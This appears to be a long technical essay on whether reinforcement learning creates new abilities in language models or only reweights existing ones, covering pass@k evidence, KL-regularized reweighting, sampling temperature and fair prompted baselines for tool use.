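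The derivation also covers tool use if q is the prompted control. The probability of a tool-use rollout is the product of the model's probabilities for the text it writes and the interpreter's probabilities for the outputs it returns. The interpreter is the same before and after training, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio of π to q. If q is instead the starting checkpoint without the tool, nothing cancels, and the formula can't be used to predict tool use.

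### A null prediction for the behavior rate

As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the success rate approaches 100%. The probabilities of all correct rollouts are multiplied by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. The limit is therefore the starting checkpoint's distribution with the incorrect rollouts removed, and the behavior rate in this limit is the behavior's share of the starting checkpoint's correct rollouts.

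Suppose that a model writes code in 20% of its rollouts on a problem, and that it is correct 50% of the time with code and 10% of the time without. Correct rollouts with code make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all rollouts, and correct rollouts without code make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Code therefore appears in 10 of every 18 correct rollouts, or 56%. The overall rate of code use is 28% at 1/β = 1 and 48% at 1/β = 3, and it approaches 56% as 1/β grows. A training curve that climbed from 20% to 56% would look like the emergence of code use, even though the share of correct rollouts that use code would not have changed.

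The ordinary GRPO update pushes in the same direction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, rollouts with sound reasoning have a positive advantage on average and the others a negative one. The proof uses nothing specific to sound reasoning, and they also apply it to length to explain why responses grow longer during RL. It holds even if the behavior is only correlated with success and doesn't cause it. In the code example, the average advantage is about 0.83 for rollouts with code and −0.21 for those without.

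This gives researchers a null prediction, the value to expect if RL only reweighted. They can get it without any training by sampling the starting checkpoint with the tool, discarding the incorrect rollouts, and measuring how often the behavior appears in the rest. They should do this separately for each problem and then average, because the derivation applies to one problem at a time. Suppose a model uses code in 10% of its rollouts on each of two problems. On the easy problem, it is correct 90% of the time with or without code. On the hard one, it is correct in 10% of rollouts with code and never without it. The behavior's share of correct rollouts is 10% on the easy problem and 100% on the hard one, so the prediction is 55%. Pooling the correct rollouts from both problems would give 11%, because nearly all of them come from the easy problem.

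The method gives no prediction for problems where the sample contains no correct rollout, and a paper should report how many such problems there were. The estimate is also rough when only a few correct rollouts remain.

In the *ToRL* run, code use rose from 40% to 80%. If the same rates held on every problem, filtering for correct rollouts would produce that rise only if rollouts with code were six times as likely to be correct as rollouts without. That ratio is possible for competition problems that need heavy computation, and anyone could check it with the released starting checkpoint. If the ratio turned out to be two, filtering would raise the share to only 57%, and something other than ideal reweighting would have to account for the rest of the rise.

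### Why trained models depart from the prediction

The derivation assumes that training can adjust the distribution for each problem separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all problems. If RL makes code more probable on problems where code helps, it will probably also make code more probable on problems where it makes no difference, so the overall rate of code use can exceed the null prediction. The same mechanism can also push the rate below the prediction. Jiang and colleagues' vision model stopped using its tools within a few steps when they rewarded only accuracy. Ideal reweighting would produce that result only if almost none of the correct rollouts used a tool. More probably, the update favored answering directly on all problems.

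Chance also affects which method a run favors. Suppose two equally reliable methods each occur in 2% of rollouts. Ideal reweighting keeps them equally common. A real run draws perhaps 16 rollouts of a problem at a time, and whichever method appears first gains probability, some of it taken from the other. GRPO adds another distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single correct rollout in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, while each of 15 correct ones has an advantage of 0.26. Format rewards, tool bonuses and filters on malformed rollouts change the target distribution.

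Ideal reweighting can never lower pass@k, because it raises the success rate on every problem that the model solves sometimes but not always, and a higher success rate means a higher pass@k for every k. Yet Yue and colleagues found that starting checkpoints overtook their RL-trained versions at large k, which is one sign that the departures from ideal reweighting are large. Their result suggests that RL added little, but it also shows that the trained models lost correct solutions that ideal reweighting would have kept. It therefore doesn't prove that RL only reweights, although many readers take it that way.

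The strength of the penalty does not have the effect the formula implies either. Yue and colleagues left the KL term out of most of their own runs. When they added one with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. At β = 0.001, the ideal factor is e^1000, so the penalty should have made almost no difference. Real runs do not come close to the endpoint the formula describes. Without the penalty, accuracy on the training problems rose only from 26.1% to 42.5%.

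A mismatch with the null prediction is therefore evidence that training did something other than ideal reweighting, but not that the behavior is new. A match is more informative, because it means that filtering the untrained model's output reproduces the reported change.

### Why support alone cannot settle novelty

A model's support is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to settle the question of novelty. If RL learns only from the model's own samples, the trained model's support on correct rollouts lies inside the starting checkpoint's support, so RL can never discover a correct rollout to which the starting checkpoint gives a probability of exactly zero.

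The theorem is true, but its premise does not hold for the language models it is about, so it rules out nothing for them. The last layer of a language model is a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and so does every finite text that the vocabulary and length limit permit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. The theorem also concerns models that write all of their own text, whereas a tool inserts text from outside.

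Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given 100-token program would turn up on average once in 10^500 attempts. If any positive probability counted as having a behavior, a network with random weights would already have every behavior, and no training could create a new one.

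A usable definition therefore needs a threshold or a budget. Wu and colleagues suggest a cutoff such as 10^−4, below which training would be unlikely to sample a completion. The cutoff has to apply to the total probability of all rollouts that show the behavior, because any single long text is extremely improbable. One 1.5-billion-parameter model in their measurements averaged about 10,400 tokens per response, with an entropy of about 0.44 nats per token (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token). A typical response from that model has a probability of very roughly 10^−2000, so practically everything it writes would fall below the cutoff if each text were judged separately. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by counting a question as accessible if at least one of a stated number of responses passes.

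They also prove a version of the theorem for texts with small but positive probability, but it is much weaker than it looks. The bound on the probability of such a text after an update contains the term exp(1/β) · √(2δ), where δ is the KL divergence that training had allowed before the update. At 1/β = 1 and δ = 0.02, that term alone is 0.54, so the bound permits a text of negligible probability to become the most likely one even in a model that has barely moved. At 1/β = 10 and the same δ, the bound exceeds 1 and therefore excludes nothing.

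Any cutoff also creates borderline cases. A behavior whose rate rises from 0.009% to 0.011% crosses a 0.01% cutoff, but the change is of no interest. Reporting both rates with their uncertainty avoids this problem.

### Strategies with several steps

Reweighting can have a large effect on how often a model completes a behavior that requires several good choices in a row. Suppose a strategy consists of five choices, such as searching for the right name, opening the right result, searching again, checking a date and answering. If the model makes each choice correctly with probability 0.2, independently of the others, it completes the strategy in 0.2^5 ≈ 0.03% of rollouts. If RL raises each probability to 0.9, it completes the strategy in 59%.

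A sample of 64 rollouts from the starting checkpoint would include the complete strategy at least once about 2% of the time, and a sample of 1,024 would about 28% of the time. Most evaluations would therefore find the strategy absent before RL and common afterwards, which fairly describes what a user would notice. But each part of the strategy already appeared in one out of five attempts before RL. The odds of a rollout showing the complete strategy rose by a factor of about 4,500, which the ideal formula reaches at 1/β = 8.4.

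Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this explains some of the tasks on which RL appeared to add solutions. In graph coloring, for instance, a model has to get many local assignments right at once. On graphs with 20 vertices, the starting checkpoint solved none in a single attempt but 90% within 4,096 attempts, while the RL checkpoint solved 88% in a single attempt. They also suggest that RL may have taught the model to write its answers in the form the checker accepts, so that solutions it could already find began to count.

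The example also shows how shared weights can let RL improve a model more than reweighting on each problem separately would. A group of 16 rollouts on the five-choice problem has only a 0.5% chance of containing a success, so RL has almost nothing to learn from. On an easier problem that requires two of the choices, the success rate is 4%, and a group of 16 contains a success 48% of the time. RL can improve those two choices on the easier problem, and the improvement may carry over to the harder one even if training never sampled a success on it.

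Researchers can estimate how much of a strategy was present before reinforcement learning by measuring its steps separately. They run the starting checkpoint from an intermediate point, such as just after a failed program or a first search result, and count how often it makes the right next move. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with damaged programs did this for one kind of step. If the starting checkpoint makes each move at a reasonable rate, a few hundred rollouts from each point will be enough to detect the moves, whereas finding the complete strategy could take tens of thousands.

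### Correct answers by luck

Large sampling budgets also create the opposite error, in which the starting checkpoint gets credit for problems it cannot solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random in that range would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mathematics and consider code safer, since passing every unit test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

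Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, named for the model's "chain of thought", or written reasoning. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only the rollouts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RL on mathematics. When only answers were scored, the base model caught up as K grew, but under CoT-Pass@K it stayed behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

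This is a serious reply to the claim that the starting model already has every solution, but it depends on how accurately the solutions were judged. Checking so many by hand was not feasible, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model check each solution several times, and reported results under lenient, majority and strict rules. The judge's errors matter more as K grows. If the starting model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 100 of 1,024 rollouts, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of these, it will accept at least one 87% of the time. That error would favor the starting model, so it can't explain the gap.

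The judge could understate the base model's ability by rejecting sound solutions that skip steps, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and complete. Wu and colleagues measured the same two models on the 2024 AIME and found average responses of about 1,250 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B, the base model, and 6,900 for DAPO-Qwen-32B. The base model's shorter responses put it at greater risk of such rejections. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions on very hard problems by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

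Yue and colleagues also manually checked solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the starting model answered 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The RL model also answered 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the starting model, excluding one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the RL model. These results suggest that luck does not explain most of the starting model's rare successes, but the AIME counts are too small to contradict Wen and colleagues.

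Researchers can automate part of the check for tool use, because an execution log records whether a program failed, whether a later one ran, and what it returned. The log doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that output, but researchers could test this by replacing the output with a wrong value and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Sampling temperature

All of these rates depend on how the researcher samples tokens from the model. The temperature, T, changes each token's probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T), so values below 1 favor the likely tokens. Suppose that at some point the model begins a code block with probability 1% and continues in prose with probability 99%. At T = 0.6, the chance of code falls to 0.05%. In 1,024 rollouts that reach this point, code would appear about ten times at T = 1, but at T = 0.6 there is a 62% chance that it would not appear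 at all.

A second setting, top-p, can remove the option entirely. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, and discards the rest. In this example the prose token alone reaches 95%, so the chance of code is zero however many rollouts one draws. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both evaluated their models at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, but Yue et al. used a temperature of 1.0 for the runs they trained themselves. RL can therefore find and reward a behavior that the starting checkpoint is very unlikely to show, or can't show at all, under the evaluation settings.

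The best temperature also depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because many varied attempts are more likely to include a success than similar ones. A fixed temperature therefore favors some values of k over others.

It can also favor one of the two checkpoints, since RL usually makes a model's output less varied. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the RL model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the starting model's at T = 0.6. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's. Reweighting alone doesn't always reduce variety. In an example by Wu and colleagues, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% makes the output more varied, and raising it from 50% to 90% makes it less varied.

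A team claiming that a behavior was absent before RL should at least sample the starting checkpoint at the temperature and top-p used in training. A stronger test would try several temperatures for each checkpoint, use separate problems to choose the best one, and report the count at every setting.

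## Evidence from reasoning without tools

Most of the evidence on whether RL adds abilities comes from models that had no tools. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and software only checks the answer afterwards. Everything the model works with comes from the question, its training and its own text.

### Where the curves cross

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published the comparison that made repeated sampling the standard test. For mathematics, they started from pretrained base models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and visual problems, they started from checkpoints that already had some fine-tuning, because RL directly on a pretrained model tends to be unstable in those domains. They drew 1,024 rollouts per problem on two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC23, and mostly 128 on the larger sets.

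With one attempt, the RL models scored higher than their starting checkpoints, by nearly 30 percentage points on AIME 2024 in the most favorable cases. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting checkpoints overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting checkpoint led by about 9 points at k = 128.

The solved sets (the problems each model solves at least once) show the same thing. A 7-billion-parameter starting checkpoint solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting checkpoint solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting checkpoint had not solved. The RL model failed to solve four that the starting checkpoint had.

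The size of the loss depends on how long training runs. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it at three points:

| Test set | k | Start | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| Training problems | 256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Held-out problems (821) | 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
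| Held-out problems (821) | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 1 | 34.5% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| MATH500 | 256 | 96.2% | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

At step 150, the results at k = 256 had changed by only a handful of problems in either direction, and the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH500. The five other RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried all finished slightly above the starting checkpoint on MATH500 at k = 256. By step 450, however, the model had lost 5 points on the held-out problems, or about 43 problems. Part of this loss may be due to overfitting, so a run with more varied problems might lose less. With 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, and after step 150 accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 on the held-out ones.

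Yue and colleagues also tested whether the starting checkpoint already assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they took 16 responses from the RL model and computed their perplexity under the starting checkpoint. Perplexity is low when a model gives each successive token of a text a high probability. The values matched the lower part of the range for the starting checkpoint's own responses, so the RL model was writing text that was already likely under the starting checkpoint.

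This check used only two problems, and perplexity is an average over tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. One such token can determine whether the model opens a code block or sends a query, so the check could miss the kind of change that matters for tool use.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect from RL. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the distilled model was clearly ahead at every k. It had learned from text that it would rarely or never have written itself, whereas a model trained with RL learns only from its own rollouts.

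### Gains and losses, question by question

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion using prolonged RL, the method that gives their paper *ProRL* its name. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) summarize the argument in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (RLVR is RL with automatically checkable rewards). In their summary, earlier studies often stopped training after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop, and longer training can reach solutions the model did not have before. The ProRL team also argued that RL adds little mainly in fields where the starting model was already heavily trained, and can add much more elsewhere.

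Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models in the revised 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*. Four of *ProRL*'s eight authors also co-wrote this paper, so the test is unlikely to be biased against ProRL. The starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was itself produced by distillation. Wu and colleagues drew 8,192 rollouts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in most other fields, then sorted the questions by which model had solved them.

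ProRL-1.5B-v2 and its starting checkpoint both solved 2,388 questions and both failed 793. The RL model alone solved 48, and the starting checkpoint alone solved 175, so RL lost more than three times as many questions as it gained. But the starting checkpoint had already solved three quarters of the questions, which left fewer to gain than to lose. RL gained 5.7% of the 841 questions the checkpoint had failed and lost 6.8% of the 2,563 it had solved, which are similar rates. The other models in the comparison, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than they gained, though for several the difference was only a few questions.

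These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, on which Wu and colleagues drew up to 16,384 rollouts per problem. The results there vary a great deal by task:

| Task | One attempt: start | One attempt: ProRL | Largest budget | Start | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
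| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Transforming a row of digits (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |

The graph-coloring result is the clearest case of reweighting. The starting checkpoint could already solve every problem, though rarely, and ProRL made success almost certain. On family relationships, the RL model became reliable on most problems but stopped solving others. The result on Boxnet, where answers have to be lists in a strict data format, points away from reweighting. The starting checkpoint needed 32 times as many attempts as ProRL to reach the same score (16,384 versus 512), so the two were not equally capable. The starting checkpoint's score was still rising, however, and might have caught up eventually.

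Some scores at the largest budgets look odd. If the settings stay fixed, doubling the number of attempts can add at most twice as much to the score as the previous doubling did, because the easiest remaining problems are solved first. But on the dice task, the starting checkpoint gained 6 points between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts and 32 points between 2,048 and 4,096. The 20-vertex graph-coloring task has a similar jump, and the hard graph-coloring task has none. Jumps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, so some of the larger samples may come from runs with different settings.

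Before measuring the baseline, Wu and colleagues also had to clarify the prompts and make the checker accept more answer formats. The starting checkpoint often gave a correct answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and generally used the expected form.

Some of the apparent losses in mathematics could be due to correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which Wen and colleagues excluded with CoT-Pass@K. This explanation is less likely in programming. On one set of programming problems, the first ProRL model still lost 21 problems and gained 10.

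### Whether longer training reverses the loss

Yao and colleagues propose that shrinkage and expansion happen at different stages of the same run, which would reconcile the two sides. In their simplified model, the expected change in a token's logit (the score that determines its probability) is proportional to the token's current probability times its advantage. RL therefore strengthens common, fairly good choices first and rare, better ones only later.

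Suppose a model can open its solution in several ways. A common opening, with probability 50%, leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. A rare one, with probability 1%, leads to a correct answer 90% of the time, and the other openings never do. At first, the common opening's logit rises about 25 times as fast as the rare one's. Once the failing openings have disappeared and the common one has reached 99%, its success rate is slightly below the model's average, so its advantage is negative. The rare opening then starts to gain at its expense.

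This second stage happens only if the rare option is better than the common one and the model keeps sampling it. If both options always lead to a correct answer, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the rare one. Continued sampling of the rare option also becomes less certain as training concentrates the model's output. Yao and colleagues demonstrate the two stages in a simulation with three possible actions and rewards they set themselves. They did not track how the set of problems a language model solves changes across both stages.

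The runs that did track which problems the model solved provide little support for that order. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 on the training and held-out problems fell at each successive test. Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 300 steps and checked it every 30. On Olympiad problems, it had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other sets, it briefly solved one or two more problems than at the start, then fell below its starting level. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage. ProRL is the better test because it was designed for long training, and it still lost more questions than it gained.

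In their own experiments with language models, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, once with GRPO and once with GRPO-N, a variant that uses only rollouts with a negative advantage. GRPO-N makes failures less probable and spreads the freed probability over all other outputs, so it never pushes the model towards one particular solution.

On AIME 2025 at k = 256, the starting checkpoint and the GRPO model both scored 46.7%, while the GRPO-N model scored 66.7%, a difference of six problems. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, GRPO fell from 100% to 90.6% and GRPO-N stayed at 100%. GRPO didn't fall behind the starting checkpoint at k = 256 on any of the three mathematics competitions tested. Shrinkage is therefore common but not inevitable, and the choice of algorithm affects it.

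### Adding a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains in this debate. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all fail. To address this, the method samples each training problem 256 times to find those the model rarely or never solves. It fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then runs RL on problems in a difficulty range chosen to include some successes. They repeat the cycle three times.

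The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Before training, the models had failed 538 test problems, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had previously solved, which left 350 unsolved.

This is good evidence that a training procedure containing RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that RL caused the expansion. The teacher's solutions add outside information, as in distillation, and Cai and colleagues compare the full method only with the starting checkpoint and plain RL. Fine-tuning a model on the same teacher solutions without RL would show how much the solutions contribute alone.

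The baselines are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 94% for a slightly smaller DeepSeek model of the same kind. The evaluation may have cut off long responses or failed to extract the answers from them. If so, part of the gain could come from shorter or better-formatted responses. Wu and colleagues had to fix the same problem in Reasoning Gym.

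### Controlling what the model already knows

With a downloaded model, researchers can only infer from failed samples that an ability was missing. They can be more confident if they choose the fine-tuning data themselves and leave the ability out. Several teams have done this with composition, the ability to use the result of one skill as the input to another.

*Select and Improve* (2026) uses calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. Fine-tuning taught the model to solve two kinds of short problem. In one version, the fine-tuning data also included some chains of two short problems. RL then trained both versions on chains of three to five problems. The model that had seen two-problem chains improved substantially on the longer chains, so RL extended the ability beyond the fine-tuning examples. The model that had seen no chains did not improve at all,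 even though it could solve each short problem separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. According to *Select and Improve*, they showed that RL can teach a model to compose skills it already has, without examples of composition in the fine-tuning data. Both results could be right if the starting models differed in how often they succeeded by chance. A model that starts RL on chains of three to five parts may never sample a correct one, but it could get its first successes on shorter chains.

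The choice of training problems also matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports experiments in which a model was trained with RL on two mathematical skills separately, then tested on problems that required both at once. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the model failed to combine them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a different strategy from the one the model had practiced.

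When the training problems do require composition, the ability seems to extend further. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds problems in which the answer to one question becomes part of the next. After RL on two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on three-part problems, against 40.3% after RL on the original single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% against 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, and the models trained on single problems already solved many three-part problems, so the gain is in reliability and isn't evidence of a new ability.

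In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and tracked which tree shapes the model mastered. After RL, the model generalized to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes it had not trained on. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on trees with most of their calculations on the right. A pass@k curve would not have shown any of this, because it does not distinguish between kinds of solution.

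These experiments indicate that RL can make a model complete combinations that its starting checkpoint practically never completed, provided that the checkpoint can do the parts, the training problems require the combination, and some rollouts succeed early enough to earn a reward. Cai and colleagues' method uses a teacher to supply those early successes. They also point to controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who emphasize training at the edge of what a model can already do. None of these experiments shows outcome-based RL creating a skill whose parts were also missing.

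### What a tool changes

Tool use often consists of such combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) argues that, for agents that call several tools, arranging the calls so that the output of one determines the next is harder than learning each call. In its experiments, training on composed tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills was not always enough for composition. A model that can already write a query and read a passage may still need RL on questions that require several searches in sequence. A claim that this sequence is new is therefore more plausible than a claim that searching is new.

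The pass@k results are harder to apply to tool use, because a tool adds information that the model did not generate. Without a tool, a model can only guess at facts it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues gave the first ProRL model and its starting checkpoint 2,048 attempts at each of 433 short factual questions from SimpleQA. For 329 of the questions, neither model produced a correct answer in any attempt. More samples or more RL on the model's own text are unlikely to supply those facts, but a search engine could supply many of them on the first attempt, without any training.

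An interpreter also gives the model text that it might never have written itself. A correct intermediate result makes the next step more likely to succeed, and an accurate error message shows where the program went wrong. Yue and colleagues cite the lack of this kind of interaction as one possible reason RL stayed within the starting checkpoint's abilities in their experiments. They suggest that acting in an environment over several turns could give a model new experience to learn from.

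A model without an interpreter may invent the output of its code. Yao and colleagues show a response in which their GRPO model writes Python code, then a type error, then a revised program and another type error. They describe no interpreter, so the model probably wrote the error messages itself. They also found responses during training in which the model corrected its faulty code and then reached the right answer. RL without a tool can therefore reward behavior that closely resembles error repair, and a model may already have this behavior when it first receives a real interpreter.

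## Giving the untrained model the tool and a good prompt

If a model already writes programs, and even error messages, without an interpreter, giving it a real interpreter may be enough to produce behavior that a paper would otherwise credit to RL. A prompted control tests for this by giving the starting checkpoint the tool without further training. It can reveal the behavior only if the prompt and the surrounding software let the model use the tool properly.

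### How a weak prompt makes RL look creative

The software that runs the model recognizes a tool call only in the required format. Suppose a starting checkpoint writes a program in 40% of its rollouts but puts only 10% of those programs between the required tags. The software counts calls in 4% of rollouts. If RL teaches the model to use the tags 95% of the time and changes nothing else, the count rises to 38%. The training curve would show a ninefold increase in tool use, although the model writes programs no more often than before.

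Repair depends even more on format, because it takes two valid calls. Suppose the model always follows a broken program with a corrected one. With the same tag rates, both calls are valid in 1% of these cases before training and 90% after. A count of repairs based on execution logs would therefore rise ninetyfold.

Researchers can separate format from behavior by counting all the programs the model writes and those the software accepts. If the model writes many programs from the start and only the number accepted rises, RL mainly taught the format. In *SimpleTIR*, for example, the two counts would help show how much of the gain came from learning the format.

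### Building a fair control

The control should have the same tool, tool description, output parser, call limit and token budget as the RL model, because each of these can change how often the behavior appears. For example, a model that runs out of tokens after its first program fails can't repair the program.

The software needs to stop the model at the end of each program it writes, because some models will otherwise write their own output instead of waiting for the real one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B doing this without an interpreter. It writes a short Python program to find the distance between two points, then writes the correct output, 10.816653826391969. A pretrained model also needs a rule for where its answer ends, since it may continue by inventing another question.

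An instruction-tuned checkpoint usually needs its chat template, but a pretrained one may do better with plain text. Researchers should test both formats rather than assume the official template is best.

Researchers should also test prompts other than the one used in RL, because hundreds of updates have adapted the trained model to that prompt but not the starting checkpoint. Testing both checkpoints with the training prompt shows what the run changed. To claim that the behavior is new, researchers also need to test the starting checkpoint with its best prompt, which shows whether prompting could have produced the same behavior.

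Worked examples in the prompt are often the easiest way to teach the call format, but they can also demonstrate the behavior being tested. An example with one successful call shows only the format, while one in which the model fixes a failed program also shows repair. If the untrained model repairs programs after seeing only a successful call, the behavior was available without a demonstration. If it does so only after seeing a repair, prompting can elicit the behavior, but it remains possible that RL produced it without demonstrations.

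Researchers should choose the prompt using problems that are not in the final test, because the best of many prompts will score well partly by luck. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and each gives the model a 30% chance of solving any problem. If researchers try each prompt once on 30 problems, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 45% on average. They should also spend as much effort on the trained model's prompt as on the untrained model's, or the control will have an unfair advantage.

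### Understated starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning. They compared the papers' scores for the starting models with scores from the official Qwen releases and from a standardized independent evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting model's score, and in several cases the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated starting model. The fixes they list are the expected answer format, a better parser, the recommended temperature, the same output limit, and worked examples, none of which requires training.

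In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL. Chandak and colleagues put the figure at 64.3%, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. Against a baseline of 64.3%, the gain from training with random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2.

These smaller gains are not fully reliable either, because the starting and trained scores now come from different setups, and a better setup might also raise the trained model's score. Finding out requires evaluating both checkpoints in the same way. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their weights and individual model outputs so that others can do this.

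*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, says that the team's original results hold across several prompts, but agrees that different prompts can produce different baselines. In one test, the team put meaningless Latin placeholder text around each question. This raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, which would bring it to about 69%. The gain was almost as large as that from 300 steps of RL with random rewards. The placeholder text also did better than the standardized evaluation's prompt, so even the 64.3% scored with that prompt may understate what the starting checkpoint can do.

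### Python without an interpreter

Shao and colleagues also found that, before RL, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no interpreter. They then trained it with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The share of responses with Python code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%.

When the model was rewarded for correct answers, the share of its responses that contained Python rose sharply and then fell. By step 150, the share was 47% with these rewards and 82% with random rewards. Using the share alone to measure what RL taught would suggest that random rewards taught the model more.

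Random rewards also raised code use above the level that filtering for correct answers would produce, although they carried no information about which answers were correct. The untrained model was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without, so code appeared in 80% of its correct responses. Filtering would therefore bring code use to 80% if the same rates held on every problem.

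About four fifths of the improvement came from the roughly 140 problems where the model switched from prose to code by step 150 of the random run. Accuracy on those problems rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On problems where the model used code both times, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%.

Shao and colleagues produced much of this gain with a prompt that made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

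| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall accuracy: usual prompt | Overall accuracy: Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
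| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, the paper gives 28.0% in its text and 35.0% in a table. Only the first fits the overall score.)

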